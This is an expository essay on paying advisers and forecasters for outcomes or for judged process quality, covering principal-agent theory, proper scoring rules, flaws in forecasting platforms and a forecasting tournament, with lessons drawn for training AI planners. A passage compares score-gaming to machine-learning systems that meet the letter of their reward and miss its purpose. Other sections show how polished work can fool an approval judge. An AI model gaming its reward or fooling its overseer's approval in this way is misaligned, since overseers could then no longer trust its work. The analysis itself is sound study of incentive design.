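# Paying advisers and forecasters for results or for the quality of their advice, and what this teaches about training AI planners

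## Two ways to pay for advice, and why each can fail

A client can pay for advice in two ways. Outcome-based pay depends on what happens after the adviser gives the advice, as when a fund manager takes a share of investment gains or a merger adviser earns a fee if the deal closes. Process-based pay depends on someone's judgment of the advice, or of the work behind it, regardless of results. Many contracts mix the two, and many advisers get a flat fee instead.

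Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s as part of principal-agent theory, in which the client is the "principal" and the adviser the "agent". Developers of AI planners now face a version of it, since they can reward a system for how its plans turn out or for an overseer's approval of a plan before anyone carries it out. Psychologists study the related question of accountability, which concerns what people must justify to others, whatever they earn. A finding about pay, accountability or training need not hold for the other two.

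The owner of a small hotel who wants to cut her heating bill might hire an energy adviser. She can promise him a fee if next winter's bill falls by a fifth, which is outcome-based pay. Or she can ask an engineer to read his report and pay the adviser if the engineer thinks it is sound, which is process-based pay. She doesn't need to know anything about boilers to use outcome-based pay, but the adviser's income then depends on the weather, which process-based pay avoids.

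### Hidden effort and limited liability

The owner cannot watch the adviser work, and might not recognise good work if she could, so she cannot pay him directly for his effort, such as crawling through the loft with a thermal camera. If she could, she would need neither arrangement. Economists call this problem of hidden effort moral hazard. *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) traces the term to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it for fires caused by policyholders' carelessness rather than by lightning or bad wiring. In the standard model, a flat fee brings out the least effort, since the adviser earns the same whatever he does.

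A fee for results gives him a reason to take care, because the bill depends partly on his advice. But the bill also depends on the winter, the price of fuel and the number of guests, so an adviser who dislikes risk will want extra money to accept such a fee. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) shows that if he does not mind risk and can pay fines, it costs the client nothing that she cannot see his effort. She rewards success and fines failure, setting the two amounts so that on average he earns just enough to compensate him for his effort. She could even sell him the whole project and let him keep the proceeds.

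Few advisers could afford either the fine or the project. Most work under limited liability, meaning they can gain from good results but cannot be made to pay for bad ones. A client who cannot fine an adviser has to rely on rewards alone, which is expensive.

### Which facts should the fee depend on?

The economist Bengt Holmström gave the classic answer, now known as the informativeness principle. Suppose the client already sees the result, x, and could also see some further signal, y. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that y can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about the adviser's effort beyond what x carries. In symbols, y is useless when the joint probability of the two, given effort e, splits into

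f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x),

because then, for anyone who already knows x, the chance of seeing any particular y no longer depends on effort.

The signal can be about something other than the adviser. In Holmström's example, a repairman earns more the longer a machine runs. If the client can find out which part broke, she should pay him more when that part was outside his control. The hotel owner could look at her neighbours' heating bills for a similar reason. If every bill in town fell by a fifth, the winter was mild, and a similar fall in the hotel's bill is little evidence that the advice worked.

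The principle applies equally to outcomes and process. A result is one signal about effort, an engineer's verdict is another, and the client should use both if each adds information the other lacks. Holmström proved that even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and write into the contract. He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't measure how much value a signal has, which is what a client choosing between two kinds of pay most wants to know.

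### What a noisy signal costs

Suppose careful advice succeeds 60% of the time and careless advice 50%, and care costs the adviser $1,000 worth of time and effort. The adviser has no money to pay fines and does not mind risk. If the client offers a bonus of B dollars for success, the adviser expects 0.6B − 1,000 from careful work and 0.5B from careless work. Care is worthwhile for the adviser only if 0.1B is at least $1,000, so the bonus must be at least $10,000. Laffont and Martimort give the general rule that the minimum bonus is the cost of care divided by the amount care adds to the chance of success.

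The client pays that bonus 60% of the time, so she spends $6,000 on average to get care that costs the adviser $1,000. He keeps the other $5,000 as a surplus only because of limited liability. If she could also fine him, she could offer $5,000 for success and charge $5,000 for failure. The gap would still be $10,000, so he would still take care, but her expected cost would fall to $1,000.

The surplus also affects whether the client buys careful advice. Care raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, so at a cost of $1,000 it is worth buying if success is worth at least $10,000 more to her than failure. At a cost of $6,000, the difference must be at least $60,000. A client for whom the difference is between $10,000 and $60,000 will therefore rationally settle for careless advice.

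Suppose she instead ignores the result and pays on the verdict of a judge who passes careful work 80% of the time and careless work 20% of the time. The gap between careful and careless work is now 60 points instead of ten, so a bonus of about $1,667 is enough, at an expected cost of about $1,333. She saves money as long as the judge charges less than about $4,667.

This judge is wrong one time in five, and still far better value than the facts. The reason is that success is a poor clue to care: it is only 1.2 times as likely after careful work as after careless work, whereas a pass from the judge is four times as likely. If L stands for that ratio, the expected cost of the bonus is

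$1,000 ÷ (1 − 1/L),

which gives $6,000 when L is 1.2 and $1,333 when L is 4. An adviser who does nothing collects the success bonus half the time anyway, and the client has to outbid that temptation.

She can do slightly better by paying only when the work passes and the advice also succeeds. If the judge's errors are unrelated to luck in the result, both happen 48% of the time with careful work and 10% with careless work. The bonus rises to about $2,632, but the expected cost falls to about $1,263. The result adds information, as the principle requires, and using it saves her about $70.

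Extra information about an adviser's effort is sometimes worth nothing to the client. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) showed that the principle can fail when the client cannot impose fines. Suppose the hotel owner pays only on success, and an inquiry after a failure could show that the adviser was lazy but could never give evidence of his effort as strong as success would. The inquiry may tell her a good deal about his effort, but she can't use it to set his pay, because he was already getting zero.

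A field trial is consistent with the arithmetic, although it tested pay for maternity care, not advice. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned maternity care providers in rural Karnataka, India, to earn money for following treatment guidelines, to earn money for good health results among mothers and newborns, or to have no incentive contract. Both kinds of pay cut the rate of heavy bleeding after birth by about 21%, and neither changed the other health outcomes. Payments averaged about $252 per provider for following guidelines and $1,033 for results. Mohanan and colleagues set the rates without knowing what each would achieve, so the fourfold gap does not measure how efficient the two contracts are in general. But the trial does show that paying for process can work as well as paying for results and cost much less.

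The best argument for paying for results comes from the same trial. When paid for results, providers with advanced training reported trying new approaches, and their bleeding rates fell by nine percentage points relative to less qualified providers on the same contract. When paid for following guidelines, the two groups did equally well. Paying people to follow guidelines lets those who know less use the client's knowledge, but it gives those who know more no reason to use their own. This matters a great deal when buying advice, because clients usually hire advisers for knowledge they lack themselves.

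### What the measure leaves out

Mohanan and colleagues took precautions against gaming. Their contracts covered all the main parts of maternity care, so that providers could not neglect one part to earn money on another. The contracts also became void if a provider sent risky patients elsewhere. The theory behind the first precaution comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which Holmström and Milgrom examined jobs with several parts, only some of which the client can measure.

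The hotel owner wants a lower bill, but she also wants dry walls and guests who come back. An adviser whose fee depends on the bill alone will tell her to block the vents and turn down the radiators. Holmström and Milgrom's main example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

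In the model, the opponents can be right. The worker divides a single supply of attention among his tasks and puts each extra hour where it earns most, so he will attend to two tasks only if both pay the same rate. If the client cannot measure one task, she cannot pay for results on it, so to get both done she must not pay for results on the other either. Holmström and Milgrom proved this for a building contractor when the homeowner can measure his punctuality but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured part is essential to the job, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk and the client can measure punctuality well.

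The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that people do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, they like it. If they did none, a fixed wage would produce no work. The standard hidden-effort model leaves this out, and much of the practical disagreement about incentives is about how much good work a person will do for no extra money. The second is that the tasks compete for attention. If doing one makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task helps both.

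Process-based pay has the same weakness. An engineer who reads the adviser's report can check the calculations, but may not be able to tell whether the adviser measured carefully. The more the fee depends on the engineer's verdict, the more time the adviser will spend on what the engineer can see.

### When careless work can pass for careful

In extreme cases, manipulating the measure competes with the real work for people's attention. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which set its branches tight sales targets. Some managers met them by opening accounts that customers did not know about. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where test results had consequences for schools and teachers, an investigation found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of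 the 56 schools it examined. Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms often do harm, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all.

The worked example shows how easily this can undo the advantage of using a judge. Suppose that for $200 the adviser can polish careless work with a longer report, better charts and some thermal images from another building. If the polish raises its chance of passing from 20% to 80%, the same as for careful work, then with a bonus of $1,667 he expects to clear about $1,133 by polishing and $333 by taking care. A bigger bonus does not help, because it raises both figures equally, so polishing still earns him $800 more. The client still pays about $1,333 on average, but her advice succeeds only half the time, the same rate as for careless work.

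Polish that fools the judge less often leaves her with a workable contract, at a price:

| Chance that polished careless work passes | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile | Client's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| 60% | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| 70% | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 80% | none is large enough | – |

At 70%, paying on the judge's verdict already costs more than the $6,000 plain success bonus. Polish doesn't affect that bonus, because better charts don't improve the hotel's heating. Paying on a judge's verdict therefore makes sense when results are noisy, while paying on results makes sense when good advice is easy to fake. But people can also fake measured results when they control them, as happened at Wells Fargo.

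How easily an adviser can fake good methods depends partly on what the adviser knows about the judge. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed laboratory experiments, mostly without pay, in which people had to justify either their methods or their results. Justifying methods tended to work better. But the reviewers noted that most participants who had to justify their methods didn't know which ones the evaluator preferred, so the safe course was to think the matter through. Employees in a real organisation usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure, conform to what their superiors already believe, and blame failure on bad luck. The reviewers also noted that many experiments may have treated people who justified their methods with more respect, which could explain part of the advantage.

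This raises four questions for anyone who pays for advice or trains a system to give it. What must happen for the adviser to earn the reward, and how much more likely is it after careful work than after careless work? Who can influence whether it happens, other than by giving good advice? Who bears the losses when the advice is bad? Who judges the advice, how much do they know about the work behind it, and what do they stand to gain or lose from the verdict?

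## Forecasters paid by a scoring rule

Outcome-based pay works best for people who forecast public events. A weather forecaster can't influence the weather, everyone can see afterwards whether it rained, and he makes hundreds of forecasts a year, so his luck largely averages out. His client still needs a formula that turns forecasts and outcomes into pay, and a badly chosen formula gives the forecaster a reason to say something he doesn't believe.

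Meteorologists knew about this problem long before economists had a theory of hidden effort. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than to analyse the weather. He proposed that they state probabilities and that the Bureau grade them by squared error. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance then loses 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and added them, so his own figures are twice as large.)

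In Brier's example, ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. A section of the Bureau tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. There was some criticism at first, which Brier attributed partly to the forecasters' disillusionment at finding how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

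### Why honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. His expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster's report does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is the squared difference between his report, q, and his belief, p, so his expected loss is smallest when q = p. If he believes 70%, he expects to lose 0.21 if he reports 70%, 0.25 if he reports 90% and 0.30 if he reports 100%.

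Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and some natural-looking rules lack it. If the client paid the same forecaster a dollar multiplied by the probability he had given to whatever happened, he would expect 58 cents from saying 70% and 70 cents from saying 100%.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is also proper, and Metaculus, a public forecasting site, bases its scores on it. The two differ most near certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out that a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if he is right and loses 2.3 if he is wrong. Under the Brier score, the same move loses him only about 0.018 if he is wrong.

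A client who wants warnings of rare disasters should be wary of the Brier score, because it barely penalizes forecasters for understating a small risk. Suppose she pays a fee of $100, minus $100 times the Brier loss. A forecaster who thinks a dam has a 1% chance of failing, but says 0.1%, expects to lose less than a cent by understating the risk. The logarithmic score penalizes such errors more heavily, but its loss has no upper limit, so a forecaster could owe more than they can pay. Metaculus limits the loss by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, so the client can always deduct it from a fixed fee without asking for money back, which suits advisers with limited liability.

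### Paying for expertise

*Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (Clemen, 2002) treats scoring rules as contracts between a client and an expert. Its analysis relies on the fact that strictly proper rules, under which an expert does best only by reporting honestly, also reward greater expertise.

Under the formula above, an honest forecaster expects to lose a share p(1 − p) of the fee for a perfect forecast. This share is 0.25 when he can only say 50%, and it falls as he approaches certainty. Suppose a day's research would let him correctly put the probability at 80% in half of all cases and 20% in the rest. His expected loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, which raises his expected pay by 9% of the fee. If the day costs him $50, he will do the research only if the fee is at least $556.

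The client then pays $467 on average for $50 worth of research, mainly because the forecaster could have collected $417 by saying 50% without doing any research. She could get the same research more cheaply by paying him $167 whenever the outcome he called more likely comes true. He would be right 80% of the time with research and 50% without it, so doing the research would raise his average pay by enough to cover its cost, and she would pay only $133 on average. But he would then have no reason to distinguish an 80% chance from a 95% one.

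Both are proper scoring rules, although the cheaper one is not strictly proper, and the choice between them depends on whether the client needs an exact probability. In *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) proved more generally that the standard hidden-effort problem and the problem of paying someone to gather information both reduce to designing a proper scoring rule.

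### When the forecaster cares about something else

The proof that honest forecasts earn the highest expected score assumes that the forecaster is risk-neutral, cares only about the score, and cannot affect the event.

A forecaster who dislikes risk will report probabilities closer to 50% than he believes, because that narrows the gap between his pay in the two outcomes. With the same $100 fee, a forecaster who values money by its square root and has no other income does best to report about 83% when he believes 90%. He then gets $97 if the event happens and $31 if it does not, instead of the $99 and $19 he would get by reporting 90%. The client can remove this incentive by letting the score set his chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one will then report honestly, whatever he thinks of risk.

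Outside interests are harder to deal with. In a talk covered in The Dartmouth's *Chen analyzes proper scoring rule* (2011), Chen imagined health officials consulting a betting market on the number of flu cases when they buy vaccine. A vaccine maker could profit overall by betting on a bad flu season, even if the bets lost money. Chen thought a perfect mechanism for such cases was probably impossible, and that it made more sense to look for ways to limit the manipulation.

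The Brier formula shows how much manipulation to expect. Suppose the forecaster gains 20 cents in outside profit for each percentage point he adds to his forecast, and his fee is still $100 less the Brier loss. His best policy is to exaggerate by ten points, which lowers his expected fee by $1 and raises his outside profit by $2. Because the expected loss in fees grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the outside profit grows in proportion to it, he gains from some exaggeration however small his outside interest is. Doubling the fee halves the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. The client could deduct his outside profit from the fee, but she would need to know exactly what it was.

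Some forecasters care about their score only for a while. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a forecaster in the top 1% on the site CSET-Foretell, who was commenting on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a big technology company by 2025. He wrote that he would get a lot of points if the answer was yes, while a no could come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his old predictions.

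The assumption that a forecaster cannot affect the event he forecasts is safe for rain, but not for a sales director's forecast of his own firm's sales, because he can then make the forecast come true.

### Prizes for first place

Even a forecaster who meets all three assumptions has reason to exaggerate if the client pays him for his rank instead of his score, as most clients who use scores do. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observed in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that payment by proper score is rare outside laboratories, whereas contests are common because one large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay. Netflix, for example, offered $1 million for the best predictions of how its users would rate films.

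In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes it has a 90% chance, and whoever scores better wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which he thinks has a 20% chance. If he reports 95% instead, he wins if the event happens, so he thinks his chance of winning rises to 80%. But his expected Brier loss gets worse, from 0.16 to about 0.18.

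People do play contests this way. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one each year on the results of the US college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much exaggeration improves a forecaster's chance of finishing near the top of a contest. In the first, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others on five questions. When he answered honestly, he finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters did best if they picked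 the question closest to 50% and moved their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones. The advantage of distorting a single answer shrinks as questions are added, and in the first simulation it had mostly disappeared once there were about ten.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the client. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and co-authors that, in one standard model, a simple average is more accurate when the forecasts are strategically exaggerated than when they are honest. The average of honest forecasts tends to be too cautious, and the exaggeration corrects for this. But a client who has honest forecasts can make that correction herself, and the best methods for combining forecasts already do so.

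### What went wrong on the forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen found other problems besides rank. On a site that ranks people by their average Brier score, a forecaster does better by skipping hard questions. If his average is 0.09, he should avoid any event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if he knows that probability exactly. Where a site rewards people for answering many questions, forecasters can gain by copying the crowd. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that someone who always entered the crowd's median could reach the top 100 within months.

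Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. Nine of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster admitted commenting less, especially when there was prize money, after realising that it was better not to share.

The most serious flaw was in the scoring formula of Good Judgment Open, a public site whose owner recruits professional "Superforecasters" from its top 2%. Clients want early, accurate forecasts, so the site averaged each person's Brier score over the life of a question. But if the event happened early, the question closed and the average covered only the days until then.

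Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecaster's report q for those two weeks makes up his whole score. If it doesn't, those weeks count for only 2/52 of his score, and he can say 0% for the rest of the year. His expected loss is

0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is smallest when q is about 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore say 74%. Sempere and Lawsen compared such failures to those of machine-learning systems that satisfy the letter of their reward and miss its purpose. As a possible real case, they pointed to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecasts looked too high at the start. They did not think anyone had done this deliberately, since people can learn to please a faulty score just by treating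 it as feedback.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during the US intelligence research tournament in which its forecasters became known, but other participants voted against correcting it. Its Superforecasters now work on an in-house platform with a proper rule, but this doesn't fix the public site from which it recruits them. The flaw probably didn't decide the tournament. Sempere and Lawsen estimated the possible gain from exploiting it at 10% to 20%, while Good Judgment reported beating the other research teams by 35% to 72%.

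The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance, so that a question that closes early counts for less. Metaculus did this in 2021, and it still has to explain in its FAQ why users got a small score when they were right.

Many Metaculus tournament questions now hide the crowd's forecast at first, so that nobody can copy it. In March 2024 Metaculus also changed how it divides prize money. In some earlier tournaments, a single user had won more than 90% of the pool, according to Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Under the new system, a forecaster's "Peer score" on each question is 100 times the average difference between their logarithmic score and everyone else's. Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores and divides the pool in proportion to the squares of the positive totals. In Sylvain's example, forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762,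 $190 and $48 of a $1,000 pool.

Paying in proportion to the total itself would have been closer to a proper rule. Sylvain wrote in *New Tournament Scoring* that Metaculus rejected this because it spread the money too thinly to reward excellence. In past tournaments, the squared rule would have given the winner 21% of the pool on average, compared with 41% under the old system, and the top ten 73%, compared with 61%.

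Squaring brings back some of the temptation to exaggerate, because it rewards large swings in a forecaster's total. Suppose he agrees with everyone else that an event has an 80% chance, but says 90%. His Peer score will be about +12 if it happens and −69 if it doesn't, so he expects to lose about four points. The gamble still raises the expected square of his total if he expects fewer than about 120 points from the other questions. A forecaster who earns 40 points a question passes that level after about three questions, and one who earns ten needs about twelve. This fits Metaculus's description of the rule as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The rule doesn't encourage sharing, though, because the Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so anything that helps a rival hurts the person who shared it.

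### A contest that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty the single best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. If there is one event and the other entries are fixed, a forecaster's report can lead to only four results: he wins whatever happens, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or never. He can choose from infinitely many reports, so many of them must give him the same chance of winning.

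They therefore added a lottery, which they called ELF. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organiser adjusts it according to how his score compares with the others':

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (his score − the average score of the others).

Here the score is 1 minus the Brier loss, or any other proper score between 0 and 1. The chances always add up to 1. Nothing he reports can change the others' scores, so he maximises his chance of the prize by maximising his own expected score, which means telling the truth. For the forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival who says 90%, the two kinds of contest compare as follows:

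| His report | Chance of the prize if the best score wins | Chance of the prize under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

Forecasters now do best by reporting honestly, but the advantage is small and the winner is chosen almost at random. With one event and n forecasters, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning, which is 2% in a field of 100. Witkowski and colleagues proved that with two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest reporting can pick the better forecaster more reliably than this one.

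For contests with many events they proposed a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, provided they think that learning the result of one event would not change their forecasts for the others. Neither version works with a score that has no limit, such as the logarithmic score.

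I-ELF can need a very large number of events to pick out the better forecaster reliably. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster knows this while his only rival always says 60%. If both report what they believe and the better total Brier score wins, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of the prize after about 270 events. Under I-ELF, reaching that chance takes about 27,000. A client who can let her total bill vary has the simpler option of paying each forecaster according to his own score.

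## A ten-month forecasting tournament that compared the two kinds of accountability

A client can use a scoring rule to grade only the accuracy of a forecast, or can grade the forecaster's reasoning whatever the outcome. In the laboratory experiments that Patil and colleagues reviewed, accountability for methods had tended to work better than accountability for results. But *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two over ten months with 1,850 forecasters and found that those accountable for results were more accurate.

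The experiment tested accountability, not pay. Forecasters received scores and feedback, but Chang and colleagues report no payments that depended on them.

The tournament ran from August 2014 to June 2015, in the fourth year of the US intelligence research tournament in which Good Judgment's forecasters became well known. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January, or whether any EU country would have a confirmed case of Ebola before June. They could change their forecasts until a question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams, and accountability had similar effects on both groups. The forecasters were keen volunteers, and most were American men. Of all the forecasters, 94% had finished four years of higher education and 39% had taken part the year before.

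All the forecasters first took a 90-minute online course. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened before, to revise their forecasts as time passed and to study their own mistakes. It also covered some political analysis, such as working out who holds power and what rules bind them. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups. They told the outcome group that only accuracy mattered, however it was achieved. They told the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process mattered, so bad luck on a question could not hurt their score. They told the hybrid group that accuracy and process counted equally.

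### Scoring the process

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from behaviour. Chang and colleagues searched three earlier years of tournament data for habits that correlated with accuracy, and chose four: how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links they put in their written reasons, how many news stories they clicked on, and how many of their own comments they marked as "key". Team members were also scored on other measures, such as the length of their forum posts. The forecasters knew roughly how this half worked, but not which habits counted. Past results had determined which habits earned a good grade, but the result of a forecast was not used to grade the work behind it. A developer could build an approval score for an AI planner in the same way.

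The other half came from readers. On average, about 11 other forecasters rated each set of reasons from one to five, without seeing the author's name or probability estimate. They judged how useful the reasons were for their own forecasts and how insightfully the author had applied the training. Chang and colleagues corrected the ratings for harsh and lenient raters.

Few clients could find better judges than these raters, who had taken the same course as the people they rated, were forecasting in the same tournament, and were not competing with them. Forecasters could still pad their comments to some extent. Chang and colleagues had to exclude key comments that contained only text from a pull-down menu, and one forecaster had produced about 60% of these.

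### More accurate forecasts, less persuasive reasons

For each group, Chang and colleagues averaged the members' forecasts and calculated the Brier score of the average (lower is better). They also counted how often readers changed their own forecasts after reading a member's reasons.

| What the group answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings after which the reader changed his forecast |
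|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

These scores are on Brier's doubled scale, on which someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50. Someone who always put 63% on the right answer would score 0.28, and someone who always put 59% on it would score 0.33. The difference between the outcome and process groups is modest, but far too consistent across questions to attribute to chance.

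Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first and fall behind later. The outcome group's lead grew as each question approached its closing date. The lead was also larger on questions asked later in the season, but this second trend was only marginally significant on Brier scores, and it was absent when the outcome group was compared with the hybrid group. The trend looks much stronger when measured by the plain distance between forecast and result, but that measure is not a proper score, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts.

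The kind of accountability made much less difference to individuals' scores than to the group averages. A typical process forecaster scored 0.018 worse than a typical outcome forecaster, about a third of the gap between the group averages. Under the $100 contract in the previous section, that difference would cost the process forecaster 90 cents. The two did not clearly differ on plain distance, and hybrid and outcome forecasters were indistinguishable on both measures. Process and outcome forecasters did equally well on early questions, but process forecasters did worse on later ones.

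The gap may have been wider between groups than between their members because the outcome forecasters disagreed with one another more, so that averaging cancelled out more of their errors. The squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If one forecaster says 60%, another says 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the squared error of their average forecast of 70% is 0.09. More disagreement among the outcome forecasters would fit the theory Chang and colleagues started from, that people who answer for their methods stick to standard practice. The wider gap is only weak evidence for this, because they calculated the individual and group scores in different ways and did not report how much the forecasters disagreed. Still, the result matters more to a client who averages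 hundreds of forecasts than to one who hires a single forecaster.

Readers learned more from the process group overall because its reasons led them to change their forecasts more often, about 106 times per thousand readings, against 82 for the outcome group. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and they gained about as much accuracy whichever group had written the reasons.

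But a client who chose her forecasters by how many minds their reasons changed would have picked the process group, the least accurate of the three. The changes those reasons prompted usually helped, but the number of minds changed was a poor guide to whose forecasts to follow.

### Good habits that did not make good forecasts

In all three groups, forecasters who said they had used the methods from the course were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. The most likely explanation is that the habits partly reflected forecasters' interest in and knowledge of the subject. Someone who follows Ukrainian politics closely will click on more news stories, update more often and forecast better. Getting somebody else to click on more stories doesn't give them that interest or knowledge.

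It is unclear whether the course improved accuracy in this year of the tournament, although training had done so in earlier years. Chang and colleagues also ran an outcome group that had not taken the course, and its average forecast scored 0.27, about the same as the trained outcome group's 0.28. The process group had to show that it was applying the course's lessons. The trained outcome group was free to ignore them, and the training made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

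Another possible explanation for the gap is that the outcome group learned more about its own errors. It received accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. The process group could see how each question had turned out, but it received monthly process scores instead, and a breakdown of its accuracy only after the season. The hybrid group received both kinds of score and came close to the outcome group, as one would expect if the extra information explained much of the difference. Giving a process group regular accuracy scores that counted for nothing would separate the effect of this information from the effect of accountability. If that closed the gap, a client could get the benefit of outcome scores without attaching any consequences to them.

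Uneven dropout is a smaller worry. About 85% of the outcome group stayed in the tournament, compared with about 80% of the process group, so the remaining groups were not quite the ones randomly assigned at the start.

Chang and colleagues also compared the accountable forecasters with a group that was not held accountable, whose average forecast scored 0.41. They concluded that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did. The comparison is too weak to support this conclusion, because they recruited the unaccountable forecasters separately, through media coverage and with fewer entry requirements, instead of assigning them at random. These forecasters also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, since the outcome group did well without it, but the lack of feedback may have mattered a great deal.

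The tournament suited outcome accountability in other ways. The outcome group answered for accuracy, which was also the measure used to compare all three groups, and people who try to do well on a measure should beat people who are trying to do something else. That is fair enough for forecasts, since accuracy is most of what a client wants from them. It would be less fair to the hotel owner's energy adviser, whose measured result, the heating bill, leaves out the damp walls. The forecasters also had the same advantages as a weather forecaster. They could not influence the events, and they could learn from more than 130 questions with clear answers.

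Chang and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They had tried only one version of each kind of accountability, and they accepted that critics could call their process version unfairly vague or slow. They thought process accountability might work best in jobs where people need to coordinate, or where standard practice reliably produces good results. But they added that these jobs are also the easiest to hand over to an algorithm.

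### Why the laboratory had favoured process

Most earlier experiments lasted a single session and used tasks to which the experimenters knew the answers. A single session could easily have missed the difference between the tournament's two groups, because individuals in them performed equally well at first.

In one of the first direct comparisons, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others and state how confident they were. Process accountability improved only calibration in the first experiment and only discrimination in the second. Good calibration means that events people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and good discrimination means giving higher probabilities when the answer is yes than when it is no. Later writers often cite the study as showing that process accountability makes judgments more accurate, but Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von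 Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that the gain was narrower.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suspected that answering for results is stressful, because people cannot fully control results, and that the stress harms their judgment. Sluga (2021) notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, that nobody tested this for about twenty years. Häusser and co-authors later measured stress and found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

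In an older experiment, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to guess from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours, and told them that a simple rule would be right 70% of the time. People rewarded for accuracy abandoned the rule more often, and did worse, than people with no such incentive. Someone who overrides the rule at random in a fifth of cases will be right only 62% of the time. The experiment suggests that rewarding results can also backfire when a good method already exists and chance causes most of the remaining errors, because people treat bad luck as a reason to change the method.

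De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. They asked students to predict how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly customers, and showed them the right answer after each prediction. Some students expected to have to justify how they made their predictions, while others expected to be evaluated only on their accuracy.

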